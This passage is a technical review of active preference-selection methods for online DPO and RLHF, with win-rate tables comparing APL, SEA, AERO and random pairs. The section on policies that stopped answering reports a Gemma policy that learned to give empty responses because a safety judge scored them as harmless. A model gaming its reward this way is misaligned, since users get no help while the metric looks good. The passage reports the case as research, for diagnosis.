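Neither stage measures epistemic uncertainty about what people prefer. A request for a poem has high entropy because thousands of different poems would satisfy it, even if the system can already predict which kinds raters like. As written, the formula also favours prompts with long answers, since each extra word lowers a response's probability.

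The second stage favours pairs with a large implicit reward gap, where the policy strongly favours one response. DPO learns much from such a pair only if the judge prefers the other response. At a gap of 3, a well-calibrated policy ranks the pair correctly 95% of the time, and the average weight that DPO gives the pair is 0.09, compared with 0.5 for a pair with no gap. The rule therefore helps mainly when the policy is overconfident. At the start of training, the policy is identical to DPO's reference model, so every gap is zero and the second stage has no basis for choosing between pairs.

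This also distinguishes APL from DRTS and DeltaUCB, which select for a wide gap in estimated quality rather than in how training has already changed the policy.

Oh and colleagues report average win rates against the starting policy for 27 combinations of task, model and judge. Random pairs had the higher average in 17 combinations, including all those with the GPT-5 judges, and APL had the higher average in 10. The overall average was 72% for random pairs and 70% for APL.

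| Prompts | Policy | Judge | Random pairs | APL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Llama 3.2, 3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | Qwen 3, 1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | Gemma, 2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| General instructions | Qwen 2.5, 7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| General instructions | Qwen 2.5, 7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| General instructions | Qwen 2.5, 7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |

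Each figure is the average of three runs. Some of the gaps are within the variation between runs, but the 19-point gap for Qwen 3 is not, since both standard deviations are close to one point. In the last row, APL's policy did slightly worse than the model it started from.

APL also took longer to choose pairs, so a cycle of selecting, labelling and updating lasted 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random pairs. With human raters this would hardly matter, because three minutes on one graphics processor cost far less than a batch of human labels. But APL would still have to reduce the number of labels needed to justify the extra time, and in this experiment it did not.

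### Policies that stopped answering

A bad policy could still have a high win rate. In one Gemma run on harmlessness prompts with Beaver, a reward model for safety, the average response shrank from 206 characters at the start to 59 after 200 steps and 4 after 300. By step 500 all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%. The judge rewarded empty responses because they can't be harmful.

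To catch such failures, Oh and colleagues also tracked accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. On harmlessness prompts with random pairs, Gemma's accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points with the Beaver judge and 12.4 with DeBERTa. With APL, it hardly fell. Oh and colleagues suggest that APL may make training more stable for fragile models.

The evidence for this is weak. Three runs would give roughly the same mean loss of 9.6 and standard deviation of 15.9 if two stayed level and the third fell by about 28 points. A single failed run could therefore explain the difference between the rules. On general instructions with DeBERTa, the pattern reversed for Llama, which lost 9.4 points with APL and gained 1.1 with random pairs. With Skywork, a stronger reward model, Qwen and Gemma had large average losses under both rules.

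### What could explain the different results

The results conflict less than they appear to, because "random" and "offline" are different baselines. The random pairs in the online DPO experiment come from a policy that is continually learning, so this baseline already includes the benefit of frequent updates. The comparable baseline in the Gemma experiment is plain online RLHF, and the new method's lead over it is smaller than its lead over offline RLHF. The experiments' designs also differ in several other ways.

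| | Asghari and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size of policy | 9 billion parameters | 1.7 to 7 billion |
| Choice of prompts | as they come | highest entropy |
| Choice of pair | most uncertain preference probability | widest gap in implicit reward |
| Source of uncertainty | 100 reward functions | the policy's own probabilities |
| Training of policy | reward model, then reinforcement learning | DPO on the labelled pairs |
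| Protection against collapse | affirmative nudge | limit on drift built into DPO |

Oh and colleagues offer two explanations for their negative result. The first is that modern language models already contain most of the knowledge they need, so feedback mainly adjusts their style. The second is that the current policy's responses are already so relevant that almost any pair is useful. These plausibly explain why random pairs do well, but not why selection appeared to help in the Gemma experiment, which used a larger model than any of theirs and also took its candidates from the current policy.

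The selection rule is a more likely cause. Liu and colleagues tested APL in 2024 on models of three sizes, with the same DPO training for every selection rule. APL clearly saved labels on the one-billion-parameter model, but on the 6.9-billion-parameter model it performed almost the same as ordinary online DPO, which compares whatever two responses the policy writes. When GPT-4o mini acted as the judge, APL learned quickly at first, but ordinary online DPO later overtook it. Their method, SEA, which uses an ensemble and the hybrid rule, stayed ahead at all three sizes.

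SEA also trains the policy on extra pairs that the ensemble labels itself, so its lead may not come entirely from its choice of queries. But with the one-billion-parameter model, a version without those pairs still beat ordinary online DPO. Active selection can therefore help online DPO, at least with a small model and a noise-free judge.

*AERO* reports similar gains with newer models. It samples 20 responses from the current policy, and each member of its ensemble votes for the one it scores highest. If the members vote for different responses, the prompt goes to the rater. If they mostly agree, the ensemble labels a pair it is confident about. Only the policy trains on that label, which keeps the ensemble from training on its own mistakes. The table shows length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 scores, with the number of rater labels in brackets.

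| Policy | Online DPO | SEA | *AERO* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama 3, 8B | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

The scores in the last row come from one run each, and the simulated rater made no random errors. Still, both active methods used fewer labels than ordinary online DPO and beat it on modern models with strong prior training. This is evidence that better queries can help even such models.

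How a label reaches the policy may also matter. The Gemma experiment trains its policy through a reward model, which can apply what it learns from an informative label to many other responses, while Oh and colleagues use DPO on the labelled pairs alone. SEA and *AERO* lie between these designs because they use DPO but also have an ensemble apply what it has learned to further pairs.

Choosing prompts by disagreement about rewards also seems to help. As a control, *AERO* used the smallest Llama model and sent the same share of prompts to the rater, but picked them at random. Averaged over three runs, random picking gave a lower win rate than choosing by disagreement at every number of labels where the two could be compared. APL also chooses prompts, but by how varied the policy's responses are.
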